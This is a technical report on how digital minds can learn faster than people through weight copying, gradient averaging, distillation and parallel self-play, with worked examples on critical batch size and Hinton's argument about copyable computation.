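# How fast digital minds can learn: sharing between copies and compressed self-play

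## What it means for a machine to learn faster than a person

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets better at a task through examples or practice, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. People also learn from examples and practice, but they can't copy a skill straight into another person's head or fit more than twenty-four hours of experience into a day. Software can partly escape both limits, because a program's skill is stored in a file that its owner can copy, and the program can practise on thousands of machines at once. How much faster this makes learning is an empirical question.

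### Where a model's skill sits

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to the next layer. In symbols, unit *j* outputs *o<sub>j</sub>* = σ(Σ<sub>i</sub> *x<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>*), where the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the incoming numbers, the *w<sub>ij</sub>* are the weights and σ is the fixed function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Training changes the weights, which "capture what the model has learned", in the words of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the public release of model weights.

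*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes training as a loop with a forward pass and a backward pass. The weights start as small random numbers. On the forward pass, the program takes an example and produces an answer, which is usually bad at first. It then measures the error, the gap between that answer and the right one. On the backward pass, it calculates which direction of change in each weight would shrink the error and how steeply, then moves each weight slightly in that direction.

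A model with one weight illustrates this. Its answer is the weight times the input, and the training example has input 2 and right answer 6. With the weight at 1, the answer is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The answer is now 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. A few more rounds bring the weight close to 3, where the error is zero. Large models are trained the same way with billions of weights, usually by averaging over a batch of many examples before each step.

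Strictly, the gradient is the direction in which error rises, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Engineers also use the word loosely for the change to the weights, calculated from a batch of data, that should reduce error. The loose sense is more useful for describing what copies send each other.

Running a finished model takes much less computation than training it, because it needs only the forward pass. The first big stage of training a leading general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by a large group of experts. Answering one question afterwards takes a tiny fraction of that. Ordinarily, answering doesn't change the weights, even if a user spends all day correcting a chatbot's mistakes. The weights improve when the developer trains the model further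 and puts a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) into use. Lasting improvement from experience after release is called continual learning.

Training produces a file of numbers, so any computer with that file, the right software and enough power can run the same model. Each running instance is called a copy, or replica. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that an operator can duplicate a program's memory state as well as its code, and can start, halt and resume instances to match demand. By contrast, a medical school takes about as long to train its thousandth surgeon as its first.

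Each copy uses computation, memory and energy, and useful work may depend on local information or permissions that a copy lacks. For these reasons, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risk, treats the number of copies as an inadequate measure of what a group of them can do. Copies of one model may also share its weaknesses, so agreement among a thousand copies can be weaker evidence for an answer than agreement among a thousand independent sources.

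### Learning by playing

Reinforcement learning covers the case where nobody supplies the right answer, unlike in the one-weight example. The program learns by trial and error from rewards. In tic-tac-toe, for example, it plays a whole game against an opponent and then receives a reward of 1 for a win or 0 for a loss or a draw. Nobody grades the individual moves, so the program has to work out which ones contributed to the result.

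A simple way to do it is to keep a table with one entry for every position, holding the program's current estimate of its chance of winning from there. Finished games have known values of 1 or 0, and every other position starts at 0.5. The program mostly picks the move that leads to the position with the highest entry, and now and then tries a random one, since otherwise it might never find something better. After each move it shifts the entry for the earlier position part of the way towards the entry for the later one:

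*V*(earlier) ← *V*(earlier) + α [*V*(later) − *V*(earlier)]

Here α is a small step size, say 0.1. Suppose the program passes through position B, then position C, and then wins. The entry for C moves from 0.5 towards 1, reaching 0.55. The entry for B doesn't change, because C was still at 0.5 when the program compared the two. If the next game takes the same route, B rises to 0.505. A win therefore takes repeated games to affect the entries for earlier positions, which is one reason reinforcement learning tends to need so many games. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per unit of experience, and this program's is poor. A child may learn to avoid a trap in tic-tac-toe after seeing it only once or twice.

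Chess and Go have far too many positions to store in a table, so a neural network produces the estimates instead. Training adjusts the network's weights by gradient steps rather than editing table entries.

A program learns little against a hopeless opponent, because it wins whatever it does, and nothing against a perfect one, because it never wins and its reward is always 0. In self-play, the program plays against itself or an earlier version of itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is. Plaat attributes much of the speed of self-play to this, since the problems start easy and get harder as the player improves, as they do in a well-planned school course. Every game also yields experience from both sides of the board, and no human partner is needed. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go this way.

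The rules of tic-tac-toe also determine who won, instantly and without extra work. Outside games, something else has to judge the result, such as a verifier, which is a program that automatically checks whether an answer or action is right. It might run a piece of code against tests or compare a sum with its known result. A verifier lets self-play extend beyond games to a model that sets itself problems and practises on them. The model could still practise without one, but its score might then mean very little.

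### Four meanings of "faster"

"Machines learn faster than people" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The most literal meaning is thinking faster. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in the passage reprinted as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, compares the peak firing rate of a neuron, about 200 times a second, with the roughly 2 billion cycles a second of a microprocessor. That ratio of ten million applies only to components. Brains compensate for much of the difference by doing many things in parallel, so a computer doesn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. Thinking quickly is also different from learning. A tic-tac-toe program that picks its move in a thousandth of a second instead of a full second still won't improve unless something changes the table it uses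 to choose moves.

Running more copies gets more work done. A thousand copies can play a thousand visitors at once. But if their weights stay fixed, every copy plays exactly as well at closing time as at opening time, so the operator has gained capacity without any learning.

How a developer spreads a skill to other copies depends on what those copies have learned in the meantime. Suppose one copy discovers the fork, a move that makes two winning threats at once. If the others have learned nothing new, the developer can replace their weights with the discoverer's, and all of them can then play the fork. Sharing is harder when each copy has learned something different. If one has worked out forks and another has worked out how to block them, overwriting either copy loses a skill, so the developer has to combine them. In data-parallel training, the standard method, many copies process different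 data and average their gradients at every step, so their weights stay identical. The developer can also let the copies train separately and average their weights later, or collect the records of all their games and train one model on them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton bases a broad argument about digital intelligence on this kind of sharing. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he describes thousands of identical agents that study different data and average what they learned.

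Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour, but he adds that direct transfer needs a standard format and would not work between just any two machine minds. Genewein and colleagues likewise restrict the sharing of averaged gradients to instances of the same kind. They also warn that sharing records may not be enough for tasks that involve making decisions, because an agent can't always learn what its own actions would cause by watching what another agent did.

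Finally, learning faster can mean getting more experience per hour. A simulated game doesn't have to wait for anyone to move a piece, and many games can run at once. Genewein and colleagues describe training one specialist model on many lifetimes of simulated or replayed experience, after which its operator could copy the model.

The rest of this report covers how digital minds can spread skills between copies and gain more experience per hour. It discusses fast processors and large numbers of copies only as ways to do this.

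### Hours on the clock and hours of practice

Three quantities help define the last kind of speed. Wall-clock time is how long the training actually takes. Experience time is how long the same practice would take one learner at human speed. The compression factor is experience time divided by wall-clock time.

In a hypothetical case, a thousand copies of the tic-tac-toe program each practise for one hour at a human player's pace. Together they gain 1,000 hours of experience in one hour of wall-clock time, a compression factor of 1,000. A person would need about six months of full-time practice to gain as much. If the simulator also runs each game ten times faster than people play, the factor rises to 10,000. If the copies then spend ten minutes of the hour exchanging gradients instead of playing, it drops to about 8,300.

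None of these figures measures how good the program has become. At thirty seconds a game, the thousand copies in the first version play 120,000 games in the hour. But a tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, each empty, X or O, which allows at most 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 arrangements, many of which can never occur in play. Most of the games therefore repeat positions that have already been played. The copies also began with the same weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

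The order of practice also matters. A single learner who practises for 1,000 hours starts hour 500 with what the first 499 taught. If the thousand copies play for the full hour and compare notes only at the end, every one of them is a beginner throughout. Exchanging gradients once a minute helps, because the group then improves sixty times in the hour, but a lone learner who adjusts after every game would have 120,000 chances to build on earlier lessons over the same 1,000 hours of play. Each of the group's sixty adjustments is more reliable, since it averages over many games and any one game may be decided by luck. Beyond an amount of data per step called the critical batch size, adding more gives little further speed.

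So experience gained and skill gained are separate quantities, and a comparison with people needs both. Suppose a person needs *P* hours of practice to reach some standard, a machine needs *M* hours of experience to reach it, and the compression factor is *C*. The machine takes *M*/*C* hours on the clock, so it is faster than the person only if *C* is greater than *M*/*P*. Suppose, for example, that the person needs 100 hours and the machine 50,000, making the machine 500 times less sample-efficient. At a compression factor of 1,000, it finishes in 50 hours, half the person's time. At a factor of 100, it takes 500 hours, five times as long as the person. (*M* is not quite fixed, because practice spread over more copies can be worth less per hour, as above.) A large compression factor can hide very inefficient learning, which is fine for some purposes but not when the experience is expensive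 or no simulator can supply it.

### Two claims and a question

One claim to test is that copies of a model can pool what they learned separately to produce a better model than one copy could have become in the same wall-clock time. Pooling could fail to do this if the copies learn much the same thing, or if combining their weights damages what each had learned.

The other claim is that self-play on many machines can fit years of practice into hours. The amount of practice is mostly a matter of arithmetic, since enough machines can produce any compression factor. The claim worth testing is that this practice makes the model much more skilled, and that the improvement carries over outside the game or simulator where it trained.

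If both claims hold beyond a few favourable tasks, they raise the question of whether institutions can respond in time. *Beyond the Binary* argues that governance already lags behind capabilities, at least on the release of powerful models' weights. Legislatures, agencies and firms all work in wall-clock time, so a rule that takes two years to write takes two years whatever the compression factor. The important comparison is between the time a developer needs to put a markedly more capable checkpoint into use and the time an institution needs to notice the change, decide what to do and act. Multiplying two years by a factor of 1,000 to get two thousand years of practice would give a regulator almost no useful information, for the reasons above.

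## The theoretical case: why digital systems can share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics whose research helped make neural networks practical, did much to popularize the idea that copies of a model can pool what they learn. His argument starts from the fact that the same program can run on any computer with the right kind of hardware.

### Mortal and immortal computation

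A digital chip treats every signal as a 0 or a 1 and ignores small variations in voltage, so a file of weights gives practically the same results on any two chips of the same type. Hinton notes in the abstract of his 2023 lecture that digital computers use a lot of energy and have to be manufactured very precisely. But the same model can still run on other hardware after any one machine fails.

Hinton then asks what would happen if engineers gave this up. A learning machine doesn't need exact instructions, so its parts don't need to be identical. An analogue machine could store a weight as the setting of a physical component and multiply by letting current flow through it, which takes very little power. Each component would have slightly different flaws, and the learning procedure would have to work around them without a good description of them.

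Suppose a component in one machine passes 10% more current than its setting implies, and the matching component in another machine passes 20% less. To multiply by 3, the first machine learns a setting of 2.73 and the second learns 3.75. If an engineer copies 2.73 into the second machine, it multiplies by about 2.2 instead of 3. In a network with billions of weights, errors like this would make the copied settings close to useless.

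Hinton calls this mortal computation because the computation "dies with the hardware", as he puts it in a 2022 passage that *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes. In his account, brains work this way because the strengths of one person's neural connections suit only that person's neurons. An old analogue machine can pass on its knowledge only by teaching a younger machine to mimic its outputs, a process Hinton describes as slow and painful.

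Digital copies can share what they learn by averaging their weight changes, so they don't need to teach each other. Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He also says that backpropagation, a training method that works on digital hardware, scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

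The argument has a gap between its last two steps. Separating software from hardware is enough to let an owner copy a model, but pooling what several copies have learned also requires that a given weight play the same role in each of them. This is true of copies that have just started from the same file, and becomes less true the longer they train separately.

### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton came to this view late. His 2022 paper presented mortal computation as a promising way to build low-power machines. *Hinton* (2023), a post by the pseudonymous writer the gears to ascension, describes a talk from the same period. In that talk, Hinton expected future computers to be pieces of trained matter, each dependent on its own defects and impossible to copy exactly. By his University of Toronto lecture on 27 October 2023, he was arguing that digital systems had the advantage.

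Hinton explained the change in a June 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. CEOInterviews' extract *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* gives one cause: chatbots, particularly early ones at Google, could explain why a joke was funny, which had always been his test of real understanding. *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, also from CEOInterviews, gives the other. He had always believed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter, but then "suddenly realized" that digital systems, because they can be copied, had something much better.

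Engineers had been averaging gradients across machines for about a decade when the point about copies was made. Unlike the jokes, which were new evidence about what models could do, the point was a new judgement about an existing practice, so it deserves the same scrutiny it would have received in 2013.

The 2026 version of the argument is close to the 2023 one but adds a figure. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that if the model has a trillion connections, the copies exchange "of the order of a trillion bits". Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed.

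### What a trillion bits measures

In lectures, Hinton compares this exchange with human speech, at about 100 bits a sentence. The resulting ratio varies widely. Stellar Moments' *Hinton living with alien beings*, a third-party summary of one lecture, quotes him as saying that copies share information "billions of times more efficiently" than people. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton AI and our future* compares 100 bits with a billion and gets a factor of ten million, and the Bristol abstract has "millions of times". A trillion bits would give a factor of ten billion. Much of the variation comes from the assumed size of the model, because every extra weight makes the message longer.

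A trillion bits allows one bit for each weight. Developers commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers, so a full set takes

10<sup>12</sup> × 16 = 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, or 2 terabytes.

A fast data-centre link carries 400 gigabits (4 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits) a second, so the transfer takes 40 seconds if the link runs at full speed and the machines at each end can keep up. A person who spoke one 100-bit sentence every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to convey as many bits.

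The length of the message depends only on the number of weights and the precision of each. A copy sends 2 terabytes whether it has studied one sentence, studied a library, or learned nothing because its data was corrupted. So it doesn't follow that the copies learn in 40 seconds what would take people 25,000 years.

A copy's update can't contain more new information about the world than the data it was computed from. All the copies start from the same weights and follow the same procedure, so anyone who has those weights and one copy's data can recompute that copy's update (given any random choices made along the way). If a copy reads 10,000 sentences between exchanges, those sentences contain a million bits at Hinton's rate. The update is 16 million times longer, but it can contain at most a million bits of new information about the world.

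In this example, sending the sentences would take far less bandwidth than sending updates, but sending updates saves computation. If a thousand copies each received everyone's sentences, each would have to study all ten million. By exchanging updates, each studies only 10,000 and benefits from the rest. The gain from averaging therefore comes from dividing the work, and the amount of data sent is mostly a drawback.

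Copies must learn far fewer bits than they send one another. Bostrom, in a passage that AI Impacts reprints, cites an estimate that an adult human brain stores about a billion bits. In data-parallel training, copies exchange updates at every step. If every bit sent were a bit learned, a single trillion-bit exchange would pass on as much information as a thousand brains store.

On the human side, counting bits understates how much a sentence can convey. "The bridge is closed" takes very few bits, but it can change a driver's whole route because the driver already knows the town. A million people can also read the same book, although each has to learn from it separately. Hinton's ratio is a reasonable comparison of channels, but it doesn't measure how much faster copies learn.

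### Copying, averaging and teaching

The word "sharing" covers three operations that differ greatly in speed and in what they require.

Only copying finished weights is nearly instant. The 40 seconds above is the time to copy them to one recipient. If every machine that has the file passes it to one that doesn't, the number of machines with the file doubles each round and reaches 1,024 after ten rounds, in less than seven minutes. Machines can distribute the file even faster by forwarding pieces as they arrive. The recipients need compatible software and enough memory, and the owner must be willing to lose anything they have learned since the last copy. These times don't include the months of training that produced the weights.

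Averaging the updates of copies that are still learning is slower, because they have to do it again and again. If *n* copies start with the same weights *w*, and copy *k* calculates the gradient *g<sub>k</sub>* from its own data, then every copy makes the same change:

*w* ← *w* − η × (*g*<sub>1</sub> + … + *g<sub>n</sub>*)/*n*

where η is the step size. Take the one-weight model from earlier, with its weight at 1 and a step size of 0.05. One copy sees input 2 with right answer 6 and calculates a slope of −16. Another sees input 1 with right answer 3 and calculates −4. The average is −10, so both copies move to 1.5. A single learner that averaged over both examples would have made exactly the same move.

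This equivalence holds in general when the copies process equal amounts of data. In Stellar Moments, Hinton imagines a thousand university students who each take one course and keep sharing weights until they all know the content of every course. Ordinary data-parallel training differs from this analogy because each copy gets only a small slice of the common data before exchanging its gradient. Together the copies behave like one student reading a thousand pages at a time, with little further gain in speed past the critical batch size.

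Repeating the exchange also takes a lot of time. In a standard method, each copy sends and receives about twice the size of the update, however many copies take part. For a 2-terabyte update over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link, that takes about 80 seconds. With one exchange per step, a training run of 100,000 steps would spend about 93 days on exchanges. In practice, a model this large is spread over many chips with their own links, and a hundred links would cut the 93 days to about 22 hours. Copies can also exchange updates less often, as in experiments on low-communication training.

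Letting the copies work alone for longer risks a different problem, because averaging two good networks can produce a bad one. For example, a network with two units might output σ(*ax*) + σ(*bx*), where σ turns negative numbers into zero. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, it gives the size of *x* without its sign, so 3 and −3 both produce 3. With *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, the units swap roles and the output is the same. Averaging the two networks sets both weights to 0, so the output is always 0. Such swaps are unlikely between copies that have only just left a common starting point, but may well have happened between networks that began from different random weights.

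Teaching by example, or distillation, avoids the problem because the models don't exchange weights. A developer gives a teacher model a large set of questions and trains a student model to reproduce its answers. The two models can have entirely different designs, but the student needs its own training and learns only what the questions bring out. Each example can teach more if the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next word, since the student then also learns which wrong answers were nearly right. A student may even pick up traits that aren't visible in the examples, a possibility that experiments on trait transfer examine.

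Distillation is the digital version of the slow teaching that Hinton attributes to analogue machines. It is still faster than classroom teaching between humans, because a teacher model can answer millions of questions on many machines at once. But its speed has to be measured in each case, and the 40-second figure doesn't apply to it.

### Earlier accounts of copyable minds

Writers on the future of AI had discussed most of this before Hinton did. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists ways that a digital mind might outdo people. Sotala noted that a child needs two or three decades before it can do productive work and costs an American family more than $200,000 to raise to 18, while the only cost of copying a digital mind is access to the hardware. Skills could be transferred by copying part of a mind. Once one mind had mastered a skill,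 it could package it as a module and give it to all the others. In the extreme case, a whole population might rely on a few modules and learn very little individually.

Sotala limited this to skills that can be separated into modules. That limit matters for today's neural networks because the weights involved in one skill usually serve others too. The closest current equivalent to a module is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for one task and adds to a finished model. Adapters are quick to share, but each generally works only with the model it was made for.

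Sotala also discussed Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job runs when it is divided among processors. If a fraction *f* of the work can be split among *n* processors, the job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster. When 5% of the work can't be split, a thousand processors give a speed-up of about 20. The usual answer, which Sotala credits to the computer scientist John Gustafson, is that people with more processors take on bigger problems, and the part that can't be split hardly grows. For AI, that suggests extra copies are better for processing more data than for finishing a fixed lesson sooner.

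Bostrom's 2014 account is similar but makes an exception for the first whole brain emulations, which are hypothetical computer models built by scanning individual human brains. He expected that they could not easily swap memories. An emulation would be software, so its owner could copy it perfectly, which would make it immortal in Hinton's sense. But emulations of two different people would store what they know in different ways, so neither could load a memory from the other.

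The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether separately built AIs could share what they learned. Their larger question was whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, partly because other AIs would be unable to trade what they knew. In a passage quoted in *Shared AI Wins* (Hanson, 2008), Yudkowsky points out that AI developers had no standard stock of knowledge to buy and plug into a new system. He argues that two AIs that each formed a concept of an apple would have thoughts "effectively written in a different language", so it would be easier for a new system to redo the learning from standard examples.

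Hanson replied that this was normal for a young technology. He argued that researchers build incompatible prototypes because they want to publish papers, but that industries settle on standards to benefit from sharing. A group that shares improvements usually beats a developer who starts from scratch. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, he had hopes for Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, and expected serious AI projects to translate and import its contents. In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, Yudkowsky still expected the first powerful AI to be a one-of-a-kind prototype.

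*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the debate, gives this point to Hanson, arguing that trading knowledge between networks has turned out not to be very hard. Its examples are that developers adapt language models to handle images and can merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights. One commenter objects that language models seem able to learn from each other only by training on outputs. Another cites research in which averaging worked on language models, but a third replies that the method requires the models to share a starting point and the early part of their training, which rules out most pairs of large language models.

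The commenters have the stronger argument about weights, as the two-unit example suggests, so Yudkowsky was largely right that separately trained networks can't exchange their contents directly. Hanson was right that standards would emerge, but instead of the hand-written facts in Cyc that he had in mind, developers share ordinary text and publicly released models that others can train further. Neither result counts against Hinton's argument, because the copies he describes all come from one file.

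### Energy, redesigns and shared errors

The most common objection to digital systems is that they use too much energy. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) argues that evolution favoured energy efficiency and continuous learning, and that current AI lacks both. *Mortal Computation* (2023) goes further and argues that general AI may require mortal hardware, partly because of the environmental impact of digital hardware.

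A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240,000 megawatt-hours, about as much as 68,000 brains use in those 20 years. Hinton accepts that digital systems use more energy. According to *Frontiers of AI*, an attendee's notes on a talk he gave in Toronto in 2025, he concluded that digital computation is preferable if the energy is available.

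Copying makes that answer plausible. The developer only has to train the system once, so using as much energy as 68,000 upbringings can be justified for a skill that millions of people would otherwise each have to learn, but not, at least on energy alone, for one that only a few hundred people need. Running the copies adds to the cost, although Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. They also warn that more advanced systems may need much more computation, which would offset some of the savings.

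Low power may not require mortality. In a comment on the 2023 post, the gears to ascension argues that most of the energy savings would come from doing arithmetic inside the memory, which avoids moving weights back and forth. If so, engineers could get much of the benefit with machines that can still be copied. Another commenter doubts that uncopyable machines would be widely used unless they were several orders of magnitude cheaper.

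Incompatible designs are a smaller obstacle for a company that runs a million copies of one model than for the rival AIs of the 2008 debate, but the obstacle returns whenever the company changes the design. A new model with a different number of layers can't load the old weights directly, so it has to get what the old copies pooled through saved records or distillation. One commenter on the scoring post observes that developers mostly retrain their systems and reuse very little. Sharing between copies therefore works best within a generation of models, and the next generation has to relearn much of what the copies accumulated.

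Shared errors are harder to dismiss, because averaging cancels only the mistakes that differ from copy to copy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* connects them to homogenisation, in which many applications depend on the same model and one flaw can affect them all. If *n* equally noisy estimates have errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent estimates. For a thousand copies with a correlation of 0.2, that is about five independent estimates.

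Corrections can also spread as easily as flaws. Once a developer trains away a mistake, every copy can have the new weights within minutes, whereas people in a profession who have learned something wrong have to be retrained one by one. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and identical copies are bad at noticing each other's mistakes. A developer can get more independent checks by training several models separately, from different starting points and on different data, but then it can no longer average their weights.

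## The theoretical limits: noisy updates and sparse rewards

Even when copies make independent mistakes, 10,000 of them rarely learn 10,000 times faster than one. The average gradient of a large batch is already accurate, so more data hardly improves it. Faster links between machines don't remove this limit, or a second one in reinforcement learning, where a long attempt at a task may end in a single pass or fail and leave the copies very little to share.

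### When averaging stops helping

A batch gradient is like an opinion poll. It uses a sample to estimate the true gradient, which is the average over all the data the model could train on. A poll of ten people is much better than a poll of one, but a poll of 100,000 will nearly always show the same winner as a poll of 10,000, unless the race is very close.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for how large the sample needs to be. They call the result the gradient noise scale, and its simplest version is

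*B*<sub>noise</sub> = tr(Σ)/|*G*|²

Here *G* is the true gradient, a list with one slope for each weight, and |*G*|² is the sum of the squares of those slopes. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the gradients of single examples vary around *G*. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the variances of each slope. Averaging *B* independent examples divides this total variance by *B*, so at *B* = *B*<sub>noise</sub> the remaining noise is as large as the gradient.

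The one-weight model shows how the noise scale changes during training. Suppose every input is 1, and the right answer is 2 half the time and 4 the other half, so the best weight is 3. With the weight at 1, the two kinds of example give slopes of −2 and −6. Their mean is −4 and their variance is 4, so the noise scale is 4/16 = 0.25, and a single example gives a good enough estimate of the slope. With the weight at 2.9, the slopes are 1.8 and −2.2. The variance is still 4, but the mean has shrunk to −0.2, so the noise scale is 4/0.04 = 100, and half of all single examples push the weight away from 3. Noise scales usually grow as a model improves because the mean slope shrinks while the variance does not.

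The next step is to work out how much progress a noisy gradient allows. If the model moves its weights by a step of size η, the loss (the average error) changes on average by

−η|*G*|² + ½η²*h*(|*G*|² + tr(Σ)/*B*)

where *h* is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes as the weights move. This version assumes that the curvature is the same in every direction. The first term is the gain from going downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, and noise adds to it, because the random part of the step overshoots too. The best step size balances the two terms, and with that step size the loss falls by

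(largest possible fall)/(1 + *B*<sub>noise</sub>/*B*)

A batch equal to the noise scale gives half of the largest possible improvement. A batch ten times larger gives 91%, and one a hundred times larger gives 99%.

### Fewer steps, more data

A developer cares about whole training runs more than single steps. If each step makes only a fraction of the largest possible progress, the run needs proportionally more steps. Let *S* be the number of steps needed to reach some level of performance, and *S*<sub>min</sub> the number needed with an unlimited batch. Then

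*S*/*S*<sub>min</sub> = 1 + *B*<sub>crit</sub>/*B*

where *B*<sub>crit</sub>, the critical batch size, is roughly the noise scale averaged over the run. The amount of data, *E*, is the number of steps times the batch size, so *E* = *S*<sub>min</sub>(*B* + *B*<sub>crit</sub>). The smallest possible amount, *E*<sub>min</sub>, is *S*<sub>min</sub> × *B*<sub>crit</sub>, and dividing by it gives

*E*/*E*<sub>min</sub> = 1 + *B*/*B*<sub>crit</sub>

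At the critical batch size, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data.

Suppose a developer starts at a tenth of the critical batch size and adds copies until the batch is ten times the critical size. This takes 100 times as many copies if each still processes the same amount of data per step. The number of steps falls from 11 times the minimum to 1.1 times, while the data needed rises from 1.1 times the minimum to 11 times. The run uses ten times as much computation and finishes ten times sooner, provided each step takes as long as before. The compression factor has risen a hundredfold, but the model now needs ten times as much experience to reach the same standard.

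The gain from using 10,000 copies depends on how much of the critical batch size one copy can process alone. The figures below again assume that the number of copies doesn't change how long a step takes.

| One copy's data per step, as a share of the critical batch size | Speed-up from 10,000 copies | Data they use, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 times | 1,001 times |
| 1/100 | 100 times | 101 times |
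| 1/10,000 | 5,000 times | 2 times |
| 1/1,000,000 | 9,900 times | 1.01 times |

Ten thousand copies can learn almost 10,000 times faster than one, but only on a task whose critical batch size is about a million times what a single copy processes per step.

### From house numbers to Dota

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on image recognition, language and games. For each task they trained a model many times with different batch sizes, tuned the step size each time, and recorded how many steps and how much data each run needed. Most of the results fitted the trade-off curve well. They then compared the critical batch size from that curve with the noise scale from a single run.

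The critical batch size ranged from about 20, for a network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for agents that play the team video game Dota 2. The Dota figure is a lower bound because the full set of runs was too expensive, so the researchers reported the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team already used. The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within roughly a factor of ten. Harder tasks tended to have larger critical batch sizes, and the critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during a run.

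The paper states that its derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions". The derivation covers only one training step, assumes the best step size, and predicts error on the training data rather than on new cases. The simple formula also assumes equal curvature in all directions, which real networks don't have. The examples in a batch have to be independent, and games played by identical copies may not be.

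### Newer estimates for language models

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Direct measurements suggest that the noise scale is a poor guide to the critical batch size in pretraining. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and briefly continued training each one with different batch sizes to find the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of what smaller batches achieved after 2 billion tokens. This critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

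Their measure may be generous late in training, when 2 billion tokens hardly improve the loss and a tolerance of 0.01 could hide wasted data. But the estimate was good enough to use. When they retrained the smaller model and doubled the batch size twice during training, it reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

The trade-off curve itself has held up better. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that it fits language models well except at very small batch sizes, where shrinking the batch further doesn't always save data. They also found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data and doesn't depend on the size of the model. They cite a similar formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to a model with 302 million weights, *B*<sub>crit</sub> = 22.91 × *D*<sup>0.47</sup>, where *D* is the number of training tokens.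 (Zhang and colleagues put the critical point where a run needs 20% more data than the minimum, instead of twice as much.)

Extrapolated to a trillion tokens, the formula gives about 10 million tokens per batch, or roughly 100,000 steps. For 10 trillion tokens, it gives about 30 million per batch and 340,000 steps. More data can therefore let more copies work in parallel, but the run still takes longer because the number of sequential steps also grows. Making the model bigger doesn't allow for extra copies in the same way. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) similarly finds that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss depends on the amount of data but hardly at all on model size.

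Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, challenge the shape of the curve. Many developers now hold the step size constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. Zhou and colleagues found that during the constant phase, small batches need less data than large ones to reach a moderate loss, but more to reach a low one. This contradicts the 2018 formula, in which a larger batch always needs more data. The paper replaces the critical batch size with a minimum batch size, below which the model never reaches the target loss, and an optimal batch size, which reaches it with the least data. Both increase as the target loss gets lower.

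Noise is a plausible reason. At a fixed step size, noisy updates from small batches keep shifting the weights, and eventually the loss stops falling. However, the experiments behind the new formula used one step size for every batch size, whereas the 2018 theory assumes the best step size for each. The experiments show that the old formula fails under a common way of training, but they don't show that its derivation is wrong.

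The critical batch size depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, as well as on the task. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compares a newer optimiser, Muon, with the widely used AdamW. AdamW needed more data to reach the same loss, and its disadvantage didn't shrink as batches grew. Better training methods can therefore raise the critical batch size.

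Reinforcement learning has a similar ceiling. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a language model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem. Raising the batch from 128 problems to 1,024 cut the number of updates from 120 to 15 with no increase in the total number of attempts, 122,880. At 2,048 problems, the model still needed 12 updates and used 1.6 times as many attempts. (That run scored well above its target when the researchers checked it, so the true penalty may be smaller.)

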